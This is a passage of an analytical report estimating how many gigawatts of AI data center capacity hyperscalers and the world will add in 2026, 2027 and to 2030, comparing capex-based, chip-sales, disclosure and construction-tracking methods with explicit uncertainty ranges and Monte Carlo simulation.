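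These revisions were all upward. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the consulting firm McKinsey also raised its forecast of US data center capacity twice during 2024. A standard deviation describes errors that are as likely to be high as low, so it cannot correct for consistent underestimation. A forecaster who suspects that their estimates are consistently low should raise the central value.

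BofA's estimate may be too high, since its 2026 figure is well above the companies' own guidance. Applying the same 35% growth to the $730 billion midpoint of that guidance gives about $985 billion for 2027, which would buy 12.7 GW.

The assumed log standard deviation of 0.20 for the timing factor may be too large. If 0.75 to 0.9 were a 90% range for 2026, the figure would be only about 0.06. But that range is based on disputed evidence about delays, and nobody yet knows how fast spending will grow in 2027 or how many sites will open late.

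### Errors that move together

Higher prices for memory and other parts would raise both spending and the cost per gigawatt. A company that pays 10% more for the same servers reports more capex without adding any capacity, and dividing by the higher cost removes the extra spending from the estimate. With an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the variance falls by:

2 × 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.024

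The standard deviation drops from 0.34 to 0.30, and the 90% range narrows to about 9 to 25 GW.

Other correlations widen the range. A shortage of parts can raise prices and delay sites, and both reduce the capacity that opens in a given year. An assumed correlation of −0.3 between the timing factor and the cost would add 0.024 to the variance, exactly canceling the effect of the correlation between spending and cost. A forecaster who includes only the correlations that narrow the range will underestimate the uncertainty.

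Correlation between errors also affects the range for individual prices. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 GPU costs $33,000 to $42,000 and that a GB300 costs 10% to 20% more. It treats the errors in these two estimates as unrelated and gets a range of $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the range would be about $36,000 to $50,000.

Adding up several companies reduces the error less if the companies' errors are correlated. Suppose that each of four equally large companies has an error of 0.20. If the errors were independent, the error in the total would be 0.10. But the four companies buy from many of the same suppliers and face similar waits for power. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the error in the total would be 0.18. Xie, Kim and colleagues similarly point out that large data centers cluster in a few places, so errors about where and when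 they will connect to the grid do not average out.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The variance formula gives an exact range when the logarithm of every input follows a normal distribution, but many real inputs have limits or a few distinct possibilities. A Monte Carlo simulation can handle these by repeating the calculation many times with random inputs:

1. Choose a distribution for each input and any correlations between them.
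2. Draw a random value for each input.
3. Put the values into the formula and record the result.
4. Repeat thousands of times.
5. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

One run might draw spending of $1,200 billion, a new-capacity share of 0.70, a timing factor of 0.80 and a cost of $56 billion per gigawatt, which gives 12 GW. The next might draw $1,100 billion, 0.80, 0.95 and $44 billion, which gives 19 GW.

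To give cost and spending a correlation of 0.5, the program calculates how many standard deviations the spending draw is from its central value, multiplies that number by 0.5, and adds 0.87 times a new random draw. The result determines the cost. With 10,000 runs, the ends of the range are usually within about 1% of the exact answer, so the assumptions matter far more than the number of runs.

With the assumptions in the table, the runs average 15.9 GW, slightly above the median of 15 GW, because a few runs produce very high results. The median is the better headline figure, since half of the results fall on each side of it.

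The simulation also shows a flaw in those assumptions. In about 23% of runs, the timing factor is above 1, which would normally require companies to cut their spending and so is inconsistent with 35% growth. In about another 3%, the new-capacity share is above 1, which is impossible. Redrawing every timing factor above 1 lowers the median to about 14 GW and the range to about 8 to 23 GW.

### Published estimates with simulated ranges

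Few published estimates of AI capacity carry their uncertainty through in this way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does, although it estimates capacity that already exists. Its estimate for OpenAI starts from OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and sets a range for each adjustment. For example, it assumes that chips go into use half a quarter to two quarters after they are sold, and that other computing equipment adds 0% to 35% to the servers' power needs.

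The simulation based on power gives OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Epoch AI also ran a separate simulation based on rental prices and OpenAI's 2025 cloud computing spending of $16.3 billion, which gives 1.64 million, with a range of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The log standard deviation is about 0.17 for the power estimate and 0.23 for the spending estimate. So even for a year that has ended, converting dollars into computing power leaves an error about two-thirds as large as the 0.34 in the 2027 example.

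The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the spending estimate was 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power estimate was 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity directly, whereas yearly spending has to be converted into a year-end rate.

Epoch AI also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in its estimates of Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 spending, presumably because a mistake about what the reported figures include would affect both years.

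Some of its ranges are useful for checking the assumptions in the 2027 example. It estimates that 55% to 87% of Google's AI chips and 62% to 90% of Meta's were in use at the end of 2025, which implies log standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.11. These ranges cover only the delay between buying a chip and using it. The timing factor also depends on unfinished buildings, so a log standard deviation of 0.20 is reasonable for a cautious forecast.

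Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, simulate the growth of AI data centers site by site. They multiply each site's power by the chance that the project goes ahead, the share of it that is running, its utilization and, where needed, its PUE. They repeat the calculation 5,000 times with different values. Their central forecast is 48.5 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030.

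The published ranges cover electricity use and emissions. Under current climate policies, the forecast for 2030 is 68.7 million tonnes of emissions, with a 90% range of 60.8 million to 73.9 million. That implies a log standard deviation of only 0.06, even for a forecast four years ahead.

The range is narrow partly because the simulation holds directly reported power figures and emissions per unit of electricity fixed, and separately treats uncertainty about which sites are used for AI. If it also draws values for each site independently, most of the errors for individual sites will cancel in the total. Emissions fall to 48.3 million tonnes in a scenario that reaches net zero by 2050, so climate policy alone makes a bigger difference than the whole simulated range.

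Ranges can also be too narrow because conditions change. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) tested short-term forecasts of the power used by a cluster of 448 GPUs. After the cluster's workload changed, ranges that should have contained the actual value 90% of the time did so only 63% of the time. Updating the ranges as new data came in raised the figure to 87%, but a forecast for 2027 can't be corrected daily in this way.

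Comparing an estimate with later disclosures can reveal errors that its range did not cover. Epoch AI estimated from Nvidia's revenue that the company had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive said it was 3 million. Using the lowest prices in Epoch AI's ranges would raise its estimate by only about 13%, to roughly 2.9 million, so prices alone do not explain the gap. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little of Nvidia's revenue to Blackwell.

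Many forecasts give no range. AI 2027's forecast, published in April 2025, put 2027 spending on AI data centers at $1 trillion and the power they need at 62 GW, and labeled this part of its work "uncertain but informed". Readers can't tell from that label whether the forecaster considered 40 GW or 90 GW plausible.

### Errors in trends

A forecast that looks several years ahead also needs the cost drift, which depends on how fast chips' performance per watt and per dollar improve. On the logarithmic scale, the drift is the growth in performance per watt minus the growth in performance per dollar. Suppose that each growth rate has an error of 0.07 a year. If the two errors are independent, the error in the drift is:

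√(0.07² + 0.07²) = 0.10

They are probably not independent, because both measures depend on the chip's speed. A chip that is faster than expected does better on both. With an assumed correlation of 0.7, the error in the drift is only 0.054:

√(0.07² + 0.07² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.07 × 0.07) = 0.054

The 0.07 is an assumption, but the evidence supports it reasonably well. The confidence intervals in Epoch AI's 2023 study of AI accelerators imply errors of about 0.06 a year for performance per dollar and 0.015 for performance per watt. Those intervals cover only the scatter in past data, so forecast errors should be larger.

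A mistaken growth rate adds the same error every year, so the total error is four times as large after four years as after one. Errors that are independent each year partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of years and is only twice as large after four years. The table shows the log standard deviation of the cost after one, three and five years.

| Years ahead | Error persists, trends independent | Error persists, trends correlated at 0.7 | New error each year, trends independent |
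|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

If a gigawatt costs $50 billion now and the forecaster expects no drift, the 90% range for its cost after five years is $22 billion to $113 billion when the error persists and the trends are independent. When the errors are new each year, the range is $35 billion to $72 billion. These ranges are calculated as if the whole cost were hardware, but hardware makes up only about 70% of it, so the ranges for a complete site would be narrower.

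Real forecasts contain both temporary and persistent errors. A late chip generation lowers one year's improvement and raises the next, so that error soon disappears. Assuming that hardware gets 6% cheaper per watt each year when it actually gets 8% more expensive is a persistent error, and the published trends are consistent with either rate. Persistent errors dominate long forecasts because they grow faster.

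### Errors of definition

Some errors, such as confusing facility capacity with IT capacity, can change the estimate by only a few distinct amounts. The 15 GW in the 2027 example is facility capacity, equivalent to 11.5 to 12.5 GW of IT capacity. More cost data would not correct this error, and averaging the two figures would give a number that is wrong under both definitions.

The 2027 spending figure is also uncertain. BofA's $1,163 billion appears with a forecast that the companies will spend $163 billion more than their operations bring in. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, conto salato per le big tech* (2026) attributes that shortfall to five companies, including Oracle. But Inc. Russia reports that in August the bank expected the other four alone to spend about $1.2 trillion.

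Citi's forecasts suggest that BofA's figure is more likely to cover five companies than four. They total $801 billion for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, so if BofA's figure covered only those three and Microsoft, it would leave $362 billion for Microsoft, more than twice its 2026 guidance. Subtracting the $90 billion to $95 billion that Oracle plans to invest in its current fiscal year, including customers' prepayments, would reduce the four-company estimate from 15 GW to about 13.8 GW. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers six companies because it also includes SpaceX.

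When a figure's definition is unclear, a simulation can include each possible definition. Epoch AI does this for OpenAI's 1.9 GW, which it thinks is probably IT capacity. Its simulation treats the figure as IT capacity in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, it treats the figure as facility capacity and divides by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7. Including the second definition lowers the bottom of the 90% range for IT capacity from about 1.7 GW to about 1.4 GW.

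Showing the cases separately is often clearer. Epoch AI's forecast of how many AI models will pass certain training-compute thresholds gives conservative, median and aggressive scenarios, each with its own 80% range for inputs such as hardware price-performance. The spread between different organizations' forecasts is not a substitute for such a range. Xie, Kim and colleagues note that published projections of US data centers' electricity use rest on different assumptions, so the spread between them is not a statistical confidence interval.

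### Power, memory and finance as hard limits

The formula assumes that more money always buys more capacity, but limited supplies of electricity or chips may stop companies from spending all their money. The simulation then needs an extra step that caps each result at the capacity those supplies can support.

Suppose the supply of power, chips and construction crews limited new capacity in 2027 to 18 GW. About 30% of the runs in the independent example exceed 18 GW, and all of them would be reduced to that figure. The median would stay at 15 GW, but the top of the 90% range would fall from 26 GW to 18 GW. If the limit were 12 GW, almost three-quarters of runs would reach it and the median would fall to 12 GW. More money would then mostly raise prices or pay for capacity in later years.

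Power limits are hard to estimate because announced supply isn't necessarily available. Mughees and colleagues report that about 1,312 GW of generation and 749 GW of storage were seeking connections to the US grid at the end of 2025. According to Xie, Kim and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of such projects have historically reached commercial operation. They also say a large AI data center can be ready in 12 to 24 months, while new power plants and transmission lines usually take three to seven years. Even a region with spare generation may lack the transformers or transmission lines to supply a particular campus.

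The supply of memory chips could also limit capacity. AI 2027's forecast assumed that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two would hold growth in chip production to about 65% a year. It expected raw output of both to double each year, but allowed for newer designs being harder to manufacture. Nvidia expects its own shortage to last through 2027, which may put the high end of the 2027 range out of reach however much companies spend.

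Finance is less rigid, because companies can borrow. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which five hyperscalers' capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In late November, BofA expected the hyperscalers' free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) to fall from about $204 billion in 2025 to almost nothing in 2026 and about −$131 billion in 2027, according to 金融界's *美银预测超大规模云厂商2027年自由现金流约负1310亿美元* (2026).

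BofA's earlier forecast of $1,163 billion in capex and −$163 billion in free cash flow implies $1 trillion of cash from operations. If the companies could spend no more than that, the estimate would fall from 15 GW to 12.9 GW, so roughly 2 GW of capacity depends on lenders and investors.

Smaller developers would suffer more if lenders pulled back, since they have less cash. 金融界 reports that project finance, which lenders expect to be repaid mainly from a particular project's income, has raised about $215 billion of debt for data centers since August 2025. The risk is also shared across the industry, because hyperscalers have invested about $300 billion in AI companies that have promised to buy about $1.4 trillion of computing power from the hyperscalers. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, AI companies might cut their purchases just as their suppliers found it harder to borrow.

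A smooth distribution may understate the probability of such an event. A forecaster can include the event by assigning it a probability. If there were a 15% chance of a credit squeeze that cut capacity additions by a third, the median would fall only from 15 GW to about 14 GW, and the bottom of the 90% range from 8.5 GW to about 7.5 GW. A squeeze that began in 2027 would probably reduce additions less that year than in 2028, because sites that were nearly finished would still open.

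## Near-term estimates compared with chip sales and construction

The dollar method gives a median of 15 GW of new AI capacity for the hyperscalers in 2027, with a 90% range of 8.5 to 26 GW. For 2026, the midpoints of the plausible ranges give about 10 GW for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft:

$730 billion × 0.70 × 0.83 ÷ $43 billion per GW = 10 GW

Other estimates start from chip sales, company disclosures or construction tracking instead of a capital budget. Most are higher, largely because they cover more than the AI capacity that these four companies buy for themselves.

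### Chip sales

Nvidia's sales are fairly easy to convert into gigawatts, because Jensen Huang has said roughly how much the company earns from each one. NVIDIA (2026) reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, up 21% from the previous quarter and 110% from a year earlier. At about $30 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin, that revenue implies 2.7 to 3.6 GW:

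$107.6 billion ÷ $40 billion per GW = 2.7 GW

$107.6 billion ÷ $30 billion per GW = 3.6 GW

The top of that range is more realistic, because Tom's Hardware put Rubin's share of the quarter's revenue at only about $20 billion. Those systems would need 0.5 GW. The other $87.6 billion, mostly for Blackwell, would cover 2.9 GW at $30 billion per gigawatt, or 3.5 GW at the $25 billion Huang gave in August. The total is 3.4 to 4.0 GW.

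This leaves out every chip that Nvidia doesn't make. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Assuming each needs 1.5 kW of facility power, about half of what a Blackwell GPU needs at Abilene, they would add 1.2 GW, roughly a third of Nvidia's total. Amazon's chips are also missing. Amazon estimated in a letter to shareholders that its chip business would take in about $50 billion a year if it sold its chips the way other chip companies do, though part of that sum is for general-purpose processors and networking hardware. Chinese capacity is mostly missing too, and Nvidia's outlook for the next quarter assumes no sales of data center computing products to China.

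Nvidia's data center revenue also includes Vera processors sold without GPUs, which don't belong in the calculation. Nvidia lists Meta, OpenAI and CoreWeave among the companies building with these processors but doesn't say how much revenue they bring in. If the processors brought in $5 billion a quarter, removing them would lower the estimate by only 0.1 to 0.2 GW. Chips that replace older ones at existing sites are another source of error, since they bring in revenue without adding much capacity.

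Chips also take time to go into service. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, so most of the chips that Nvidia sold between August and October would start running between November and the following spring. Microsoft shortened the last step, from a GPU's arrival to its first use, by nearly 50% in its largest regions during fiscal 2026.

Estimating capacity for all of 2026 requires about a year of sales. Nvidia's growth rates imply data center revenue of about $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026. At a steady growth rate, revenue for the four quarters to October 2026 totals about $330 billion. Allowing for the delay before chips start operating, that corresponds to 11 to 13 GW of Nvidia capacity opening worldwide in 2026. Adding a third for other chips gives 14 to 17 GW.

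The dollar method gives a similar worldwide figure. BofA expects $1 trillion of data center spending in 2026, at an average of $49 billion per gigawatt:

$1,000 billion × 0.83 ÷ $49 billion per GW = 17 GW

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nvidia's $330 billion makes up about a third of BofA's $1 trillion. BofA's total also includes data centers that have little to do with AI.

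For 2027, Nvidia's guidance covers only the first few months of relevant sales. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January, which has an extra week. If data centers keep their 93% share of revenue, their sales would be about $112 billion in a quarter of normal length. At Rubin's $40 billion per gigawatt, a year of sales at that level would supply 11 GW. If sales grew 10% a quarter, they would supply 13 GW, and if they grew 20%, close to the recent pace, they would supply 15 GW.

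These are worldwide totals, and the hyperscalers will get only part of them. If Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft bought half, they would need another 7.5 to 9.5 GW from their own chips or other suppliers' to reach 15 GW, more than they would get from Nvidia. Alphabet and Amazon might manage that, but Microsoft and Meta rely more on Nvidia. Chip sales therefore suggest a figure somewhat below 15 GW, unless many of the systems sold in 2027 are still Blackwell, which supplies more gigawatts per dollar.

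### Gigawatts that companies disclose

Amazon and Microsoft sometimes tell investors how much capacity they have added, so analysts can divide capex by the gigawatts added in the same period.

Amazon added 3.8 GW of capacity in the year to September 2025. Its operating cash flow for that year was $130.7 billion and its free cash flow was $14.8 billion (Amazon, 2026), so it spent the difference, $115.9 billion, on property and equipment. For calendar 2025, Amazon's shareholder letter lists 3.9 GW of added capacity, and *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) puts capital spending at $128 billion.

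Microsoft (2026) reported adding "nearly one gigawatt" in the last quarter of 2025, with capex of $37.5 billion. It added "another gigawatt" in the first quarter of 2026, with capex of $31.9 billion, and one more in the second quarter, with $41 billion.

| Company and period | Capex | Capacity added | Capex per GW added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, year to September 2025 | $115.9 billion | 3.8 GW | $31 billion |
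| Amazon, calendar 2025 | $128 billion | 3.9 GW | $33 billion |
| Microsoft, October 2025 to June 2026 | $110.4 billion | about 3 GW | $37 billion |

These ratios are close to the lower estimates of the cost of an AI gigawatt, but only because large errors partly cancel. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, robots and satellites. If its cloud division accounted for 65% of the 2025 total, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, the division spent about $83 billion, or $21 billion per gigawatt. A site full of new Nvidia systems costs much more per gigawatt.

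The gigawatts that Amazon and Microsoft report also include more than AI capacity. Computer Weekly quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that the added capacity "consists of power, datacentre and chips", mainly Amazon's own Trainium chips and Nvidia's. This suggests that Amazon counts only sites with computers installed. But its figure doesn't separate AI servers from ordinary cloud servers, which cost less per gigawatt. Microsoft calls its figure "total capacity". Both companies also rent buildings, whose construction costs may never appear in their capex.

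The formula accounts for only about half of this capacity. For Amazon in 2025, it gives 1.7 GW, compared with the 3.9 GW the company reported, assuming that a generous 65% of capex went to new AI capacity, with a timing factor of 0.83 and a cost of $41 billion per gigawatt. Even at $30 billion per gigawatt, it gives 2.3 GW. For Microsoft's three quarters, a 70% share gives 1.6 GW out of about 3 GW. Ordinary servers, leased buildings and cheaper custom chips could explain the gap, but neither company publishes the breakdown needed to test this. Grid planners should expect the hyperscalers' total power demand to be considerably higher than the formula's estimate for AI.

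The number of new data centers is a poor measure of added gigawatts. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports that Microsoft added 24 data centers in the third quarter of 2026, down from 31 in the second, while capex rose to $45.2 billion. The 31 data centers added about a gigawatt, an average of 32 MW each, but Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should eventually have 2.3 GW of IT capacity.

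The best figures for capacity added by Alphabet and Meta are outside estimates. Meta has told investors to expect its cost per gigawatt to "decrease significantly over time" as it improves its technology and supply chain and develops its own chips, whereas the cost per gigawatt of Nvidia's systems has been rising. A company that can switch between suppliers may achieve such a decrease, but the savings do not yet appear in the spending totals.

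### Morgan Stanley's totals

Morgan Stanley's analysts expect the big cloud companies to add 14 GW in 2026 and 20 GW in 2027, according to Zhitong Finance's *The era of inference has arrived!* (2026). The article attributes the combined 34 GW to hyperscalers including Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but it also calls the yearly figures additions by "the industry". Its 2027 breakdown gives about 7 GW for Google, 5 GW each for Amazon and Microsoft, and 3.5 to 4 GW for Meta. These add up to 20.5 to 21 GW, which suggests that the 20 GW covers only those four companies. The 14 GW for 2026 presumably covers the same companies.

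Their capex has to come from another forecast. Morgan Stanley expects the five largest US technology companies to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and about $1.2 trillion in 2027. If the fifth company is Oracle, the other four would spend roughly $720 billion and $1.1 trillion:

$720 billion ÷ 14 GW = $51 billion per GW

$1,100 billion ÷ 20 GW = $55 billion per GW

Those ratios overstate the price of an AI data center because some of the money goes to warehouses, replacement servers and sites that open later. Correcting for timing and for the share of spending that goes to new capacity lowers them to about $30 billion per gigawatt for 2026 and $35 billion for 2027. Both are well below the $43 billion and $50 billion in the dollar method, which means Morgan Stanley expects more gigawatts from the same money.

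Counting all capex as new capacity and keeping only the timing factor closes most of the gap. The dollar method then gives 14 GW for 2026 and 19 GW for 2027, close to Morgan Stanley's figures. The most likely explanation is that Morgan Stanley counts all data center capacity, as Amazon and Microsoft do in their disclosures, though the match could be a coincidence.

The companies' own statements fit the 14 GW reasonably well. At its pace of a gigawatt per quarter, Microsoft would add 4 GW in 2026. Morgan Stanley estimates that Amazon's cloud division added about 5 GW in its first 18 years. Adding the 3.9 GW from 2025 would bring it to about 9 GW at the end of that year. Amazon plans to double its capacity by the end of 2027, or about 4.5 GW a year. That leaves 5.5 GW of the 14 for Alphabet and Meta.

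Jassy said in October 2026 that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year, which gives another check on the company's figure. At 4.5 GW, that works out to 2 kW per chip, compared with just under 3 kW per Blackwell GPU at Abilene. The difference is plausible if many of Amazon's chips are Trainium and draw less power.

If Amazon adds 4.5 GW in 2026, its $220 billion of capex works out to $49 billion per gigawatt, about 50% more than in 2025. Only part of the increase reflects higher prices. Amazon says in its letter that it pays for land, power, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers, and that much of its 2026 spending will earn revenue in 2027 and 2028.

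### Construction tracking

Forecasters can also use satellite photographs and permits to count the data centers under construction. The count covers sites regardless of who pays for them, including leased ones.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel of SemiAnalysis forecast in *Datacenters 2027* (2026) that the world will add more than 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027, up from the firm's earlier forecast of 43 GW. Their best evidence is 40 campuses with more than 24 GW in advanced construction, all due in 2027. Most are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. SemiAnalysis says it tracks several hundred other sites at an advanced stage.

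The forecast also relies on signs of future construction. US hyperscalers are starting work on more capacity each quarter than ever before, and two companies account for much of the increase. Tenants have signed slightly under $1 trillion of data center leases in 2026 that they would have to pay even if they needed less space. SemiAnalysis says it adjusts developers' schedules for delays and has flagged late sites, including one of Oracle's in New Mexico.

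Brad Gerstner, founder of the investment firm Altimeter, thinks the 43 GW forecast was too aggressive and expects about 25 GW. SemiAnalysis reports that he called this a "hunch", but it has an interest in making the rival estimate look like guesswork, because it sells access to the data behind its own and promotes that product throughout the article. There are still good reasons to doubt the higher forecast, since many US projects due in 2026 may open late and Epoch AI's forecasts for individual sites have been too optimistic.

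Delays alone are unlikely to bring the total down to 25 GW. If 40% of projects slipped by three months, 50 GW would fall to about 44 GW. The 40 campuses in advanced construction would by themselves nearly reach Gerstner's worldwide total. For 25 GW to be the correct total for finished buildings, either many of those campuses would have to add no capacity during the year, or the hundreds of other sites would have to add almost none.

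Money and chips are bigger obstacles. Fitting out 50 GW with Rubin systems would cost $2.5 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt, about twice what Morgan Stanley expects the five largest companies to spend in 2027. If BofA's $1 trillion of worldwide spending grew 35%, it would pay for much less:

$1,350 billion × 0.86 ÷ $50 billion per GW = 23 GW

SemiAnalysis accepts that its forecast implies "unthinkable capex numbers" and says interest rates would have to rise sharply to attract the money. It also warns that memory and processors may replace data centers and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028.

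| Estimate | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar method, hyperscaler capex | AI capacity that hyperscalers buy | 10 GW | 15 GW |
| Nvidia's sales | Nvidia systems worldwide | 11–13 GW | 11–15 GW |
| Morgan Stanley | Four hyperscalers, probably all capacity | 14 GW | 20 GW |
| Dollar method, BofA's worldwide spending | All data centers | 17 GW | 23 GW |
| Gerstner | Worldwide | – | about 25 GW |
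| SemiAnalysis | Worldwide, probably all data centers | – | over 50 GW |

SemiAnalysis compares its 50 GW with the size of the whole data center market in 2024, so it is probably counting ordinary data centers as well as those for AI. It may also be counting buildings that are ready for computers but don't have them yet. If so, both forecasts could be nearly right, because 40 GW or more of buildings and power could be ready in 2027 while chips and money limit the AI capacity that starts work to 20 to 30 GW. SemiAnalysis's number is more useful for planning the grid, since those sites will have power connections, and Gerstner's is more useful for forecasting AI progress.

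According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power as of September 2026. It now has 96 sites with 19.6 GW of facility capacity. If those sites also had 44% of the world's AI power capacity, the total would be about 45 GW, and adding 50 GW in a year would more than double it. The true total is probably higher, because the tracked sites tend to be large and new, with more computing power per watt than older ones.

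The power capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 130% a year. That rate can't be applied to the whole industry, because developers are also concentrating more of their capacity in a few very large campuses.

### Figures that already contain a cost per gigawatt

A cost estimate is not evidence for a price per gigawatt if its author used that price to produce it, because dividing the cost by the site's power just gives the same price back. Epoch AI seems to have estimated costs this way for Colossus 1 and some other sites.

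Ten such sites would be no better evidence of the cost per gigawatt than one. Close agreement among them wouldn't mean the cost is well established, because it would only reflect Epoch AI's consistent use of its own price. Epoch AI's power estimates are still useful for checking gigawatts because they come from cooling equipment, permits and developers' disclosures.

Morgan Stanley's totals may also be partly circular. Zhitong Finance writes that Meta's capital expenditure "corresponds to" 3.5 GW, or 4 GW if all of its cloud investment counts. That wording suggests that the analysts used their own price per gigawatt to convert at least some of the spending into capacity. If so, dividing Morgan Stanley's capex by its gigawatts would mostly return Morgan Stanley's assumptions.

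The chip-sales method can estimate capacity but can't test the cost per gigawatt, because it depends on Huang's figure for revenue per gigawatt. Raising that figure from $30 billion to $40 billion would cut the estimated capacity by a quarter. Dividing the industry's capex by the smaller capacity would then make each gigawatt look a third more expensive, without any new evidence about prices.

A real test of the cost per gigawatt needs dollar and gigawatt figures from separate sources. Abilene's reported construction cost and known capacity allow such a test, but only for the site without its chips. Testing the full cost would also require server prices, which are harder to obtain because cloud companies rarely publish what they pay for equipment at a particular site.

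## Forecasts to 2030 and beyond

Estimates for 2026 and 2027 differ mainly in scope, because forecasters know roughly what a gigawatt costs now. A forecast for 2030 also depends on an assumed future price. CNA reports that BofA expects worldwide data center spending to rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028 and $2.93 trillion in 2030. At BofA's current price of $49 billion per gigawatt, the 2030 spending would buy 60 GW. If the price rose or fell by several percent a year until then, the same spending could buy from 34 to 87 GW.

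### Four years of cost drift

The price in 2030 is today's price after four years of drift:

gigawatts = 2030 spending ÷ (cost per gigawatt today × (1 + drift)^4)

If the cost rises 8% a year, for example:

$2,930 billion ÷ ($49 billion × 1.08^4) = 44 GW

The table shows the same calculation for the range of drift rates in the evidence, from the long-run trend in AI accelerators (−9%) to Jensen Huang's account of what complete data centers have cost (+15%). The last column gives the total capacity bought from 2026 to 2030, assuming spending grows at a steady rate between BofA's figures.

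| Yearly cost drift | Cost per GW in 2030 | Capacity bought in 2030 | Capacity bought, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9% | $34 billion | 87 GW | 259 GW |
| 0% | $49 billion | 60 GW | 203 GW |
| +2% | $53 billion | 55 GW | 194 GW |
| +8% | $67 billion | 44 GW | 169 GW |
| +15% | $86 billion | 34 GW | 146 GW |

If the price per gigawatt drifts up 15% a year, yearly additions reach 32 GW in 2028 and barely grow after that, although spending rises 40% between 2028 and 2030. Drift affects the five-year total less than the 2030 figure, because most of the early capacity is bought at close to today's price. The highest total is 1.8 times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times for 2030 alone. The narrower range helps grid planners, who mostly need the total.

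These figures treat all spending as new capacity, although some of it will replace old chips. BofA's growth rate of 37% a year implies that the world spent about $607 billion on data centers in 2025, of which 78%, or $473 billion, would have been for IT equipment. If that equipment lasts five years, replacing it in 2030 would take 16% of that year's budget at constant prices. If equipment lasts four years, owners will instead be replacing the larger purchases of 2026, which would take 27%. With a timing factor of 0.92, which fits BofA's slower growth after 2028, the 60 GW falls to 46 GW with five-year chips and 40 GW with four-year chips. Replacement and timing together matter about as much as a drift of 8% a year.

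The table also applies the same drift rate to chips and buildings, which makes the −9% case too optimistic because construction has been getting more expensive. If each year hardware became 9% cheaper and everything else became 10% more expensive, a gigawatt would cost $42 billion in 2030 and the budget would buy 70 GW instead of 87 GW. The simplification matters little at the other end of the range, where hardware and buildings both get more expensive.

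BofA's totals include ordinary data centers, so even the corrected figures are too high for AI alone.

### Forecasts that start from gigawatts

Many long-range forecasts work in the other direction. The forecaster estimates how many gigawatts the world will need or build, then multiplies by a price. McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, from April 2025, projected that the world would add 125 GW of AI capacity between 2025 and 2030, at a cost of $5.2 trillion. It also gave a low case of 78 GW for $3.7 trillion and a high case of 205 GW for $7.9 trillion. MUFG reproduces McKinsey's breakdown of the spending, which gives the following costs per gigawatt:

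| McKinsey's case | New AI capacity | IT equipment per GW | Buildings and cooling per GW | Power supply per GW | Total per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78 GW | $33 billion | $13 billion | $3 billion | $47 billion |
| Middle | 125 GW | $26 billion | $13 billion | $2 billion | $42 billion |
| High | 205 GW | $23 billion | $13 billion | $3 billion | $39 billion |

Only the IT cost varies much. Chip replacement is a better explanation for this than volume discounts, because McKinsey assumes that owners replace AI accelerators every four years. The world already had about 31 GW of AI capacity before 2025, and replacing its chips costs the same whether the industry adds 78 GW or 205 GW. In the low case, that cost is spread over fewer new gigawatts, so the IT cost of each is higher.

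A rough calculation shows how large the replacement bill is. According to McKinsey's *Data center demands*, yearly additions of AI capacity rise from 13 GW in 2025 to 31 GW in 2030. With a four-year life, owners would have to re-equip the original 31 GW by the end of 2028, the 13 GW from 2025 in 2029, and perhaps 15 GW from 2026 in 2030. That makes 59 GW of replacements alongside 125 GW of new equipment. If all of it costs the same per gigawatt, replacements take about $1.1 trillion of the $3.3 trillion that McKinsey allows for IT equipment:

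($5.2 trillion − $1.1 trillion) ÷ 125 GW = $33 billion per GW

The difference between McKinsey's high and low cases also works out to about $33 billion per gigawatt, with $4.2 trillion of extra spending for 127 GW of extra capacity. The $1.1 trillion estimate for replacements is probably a little high, because storage and networking equipment can outlast the accelerators. Either way, McKinsey's price for new capacity was close to other estimates from 2025 and is well below the prices of late 2026. At $49 billion per gigawatt, the 125 GW would cost $6.1 trillion before any replacements.

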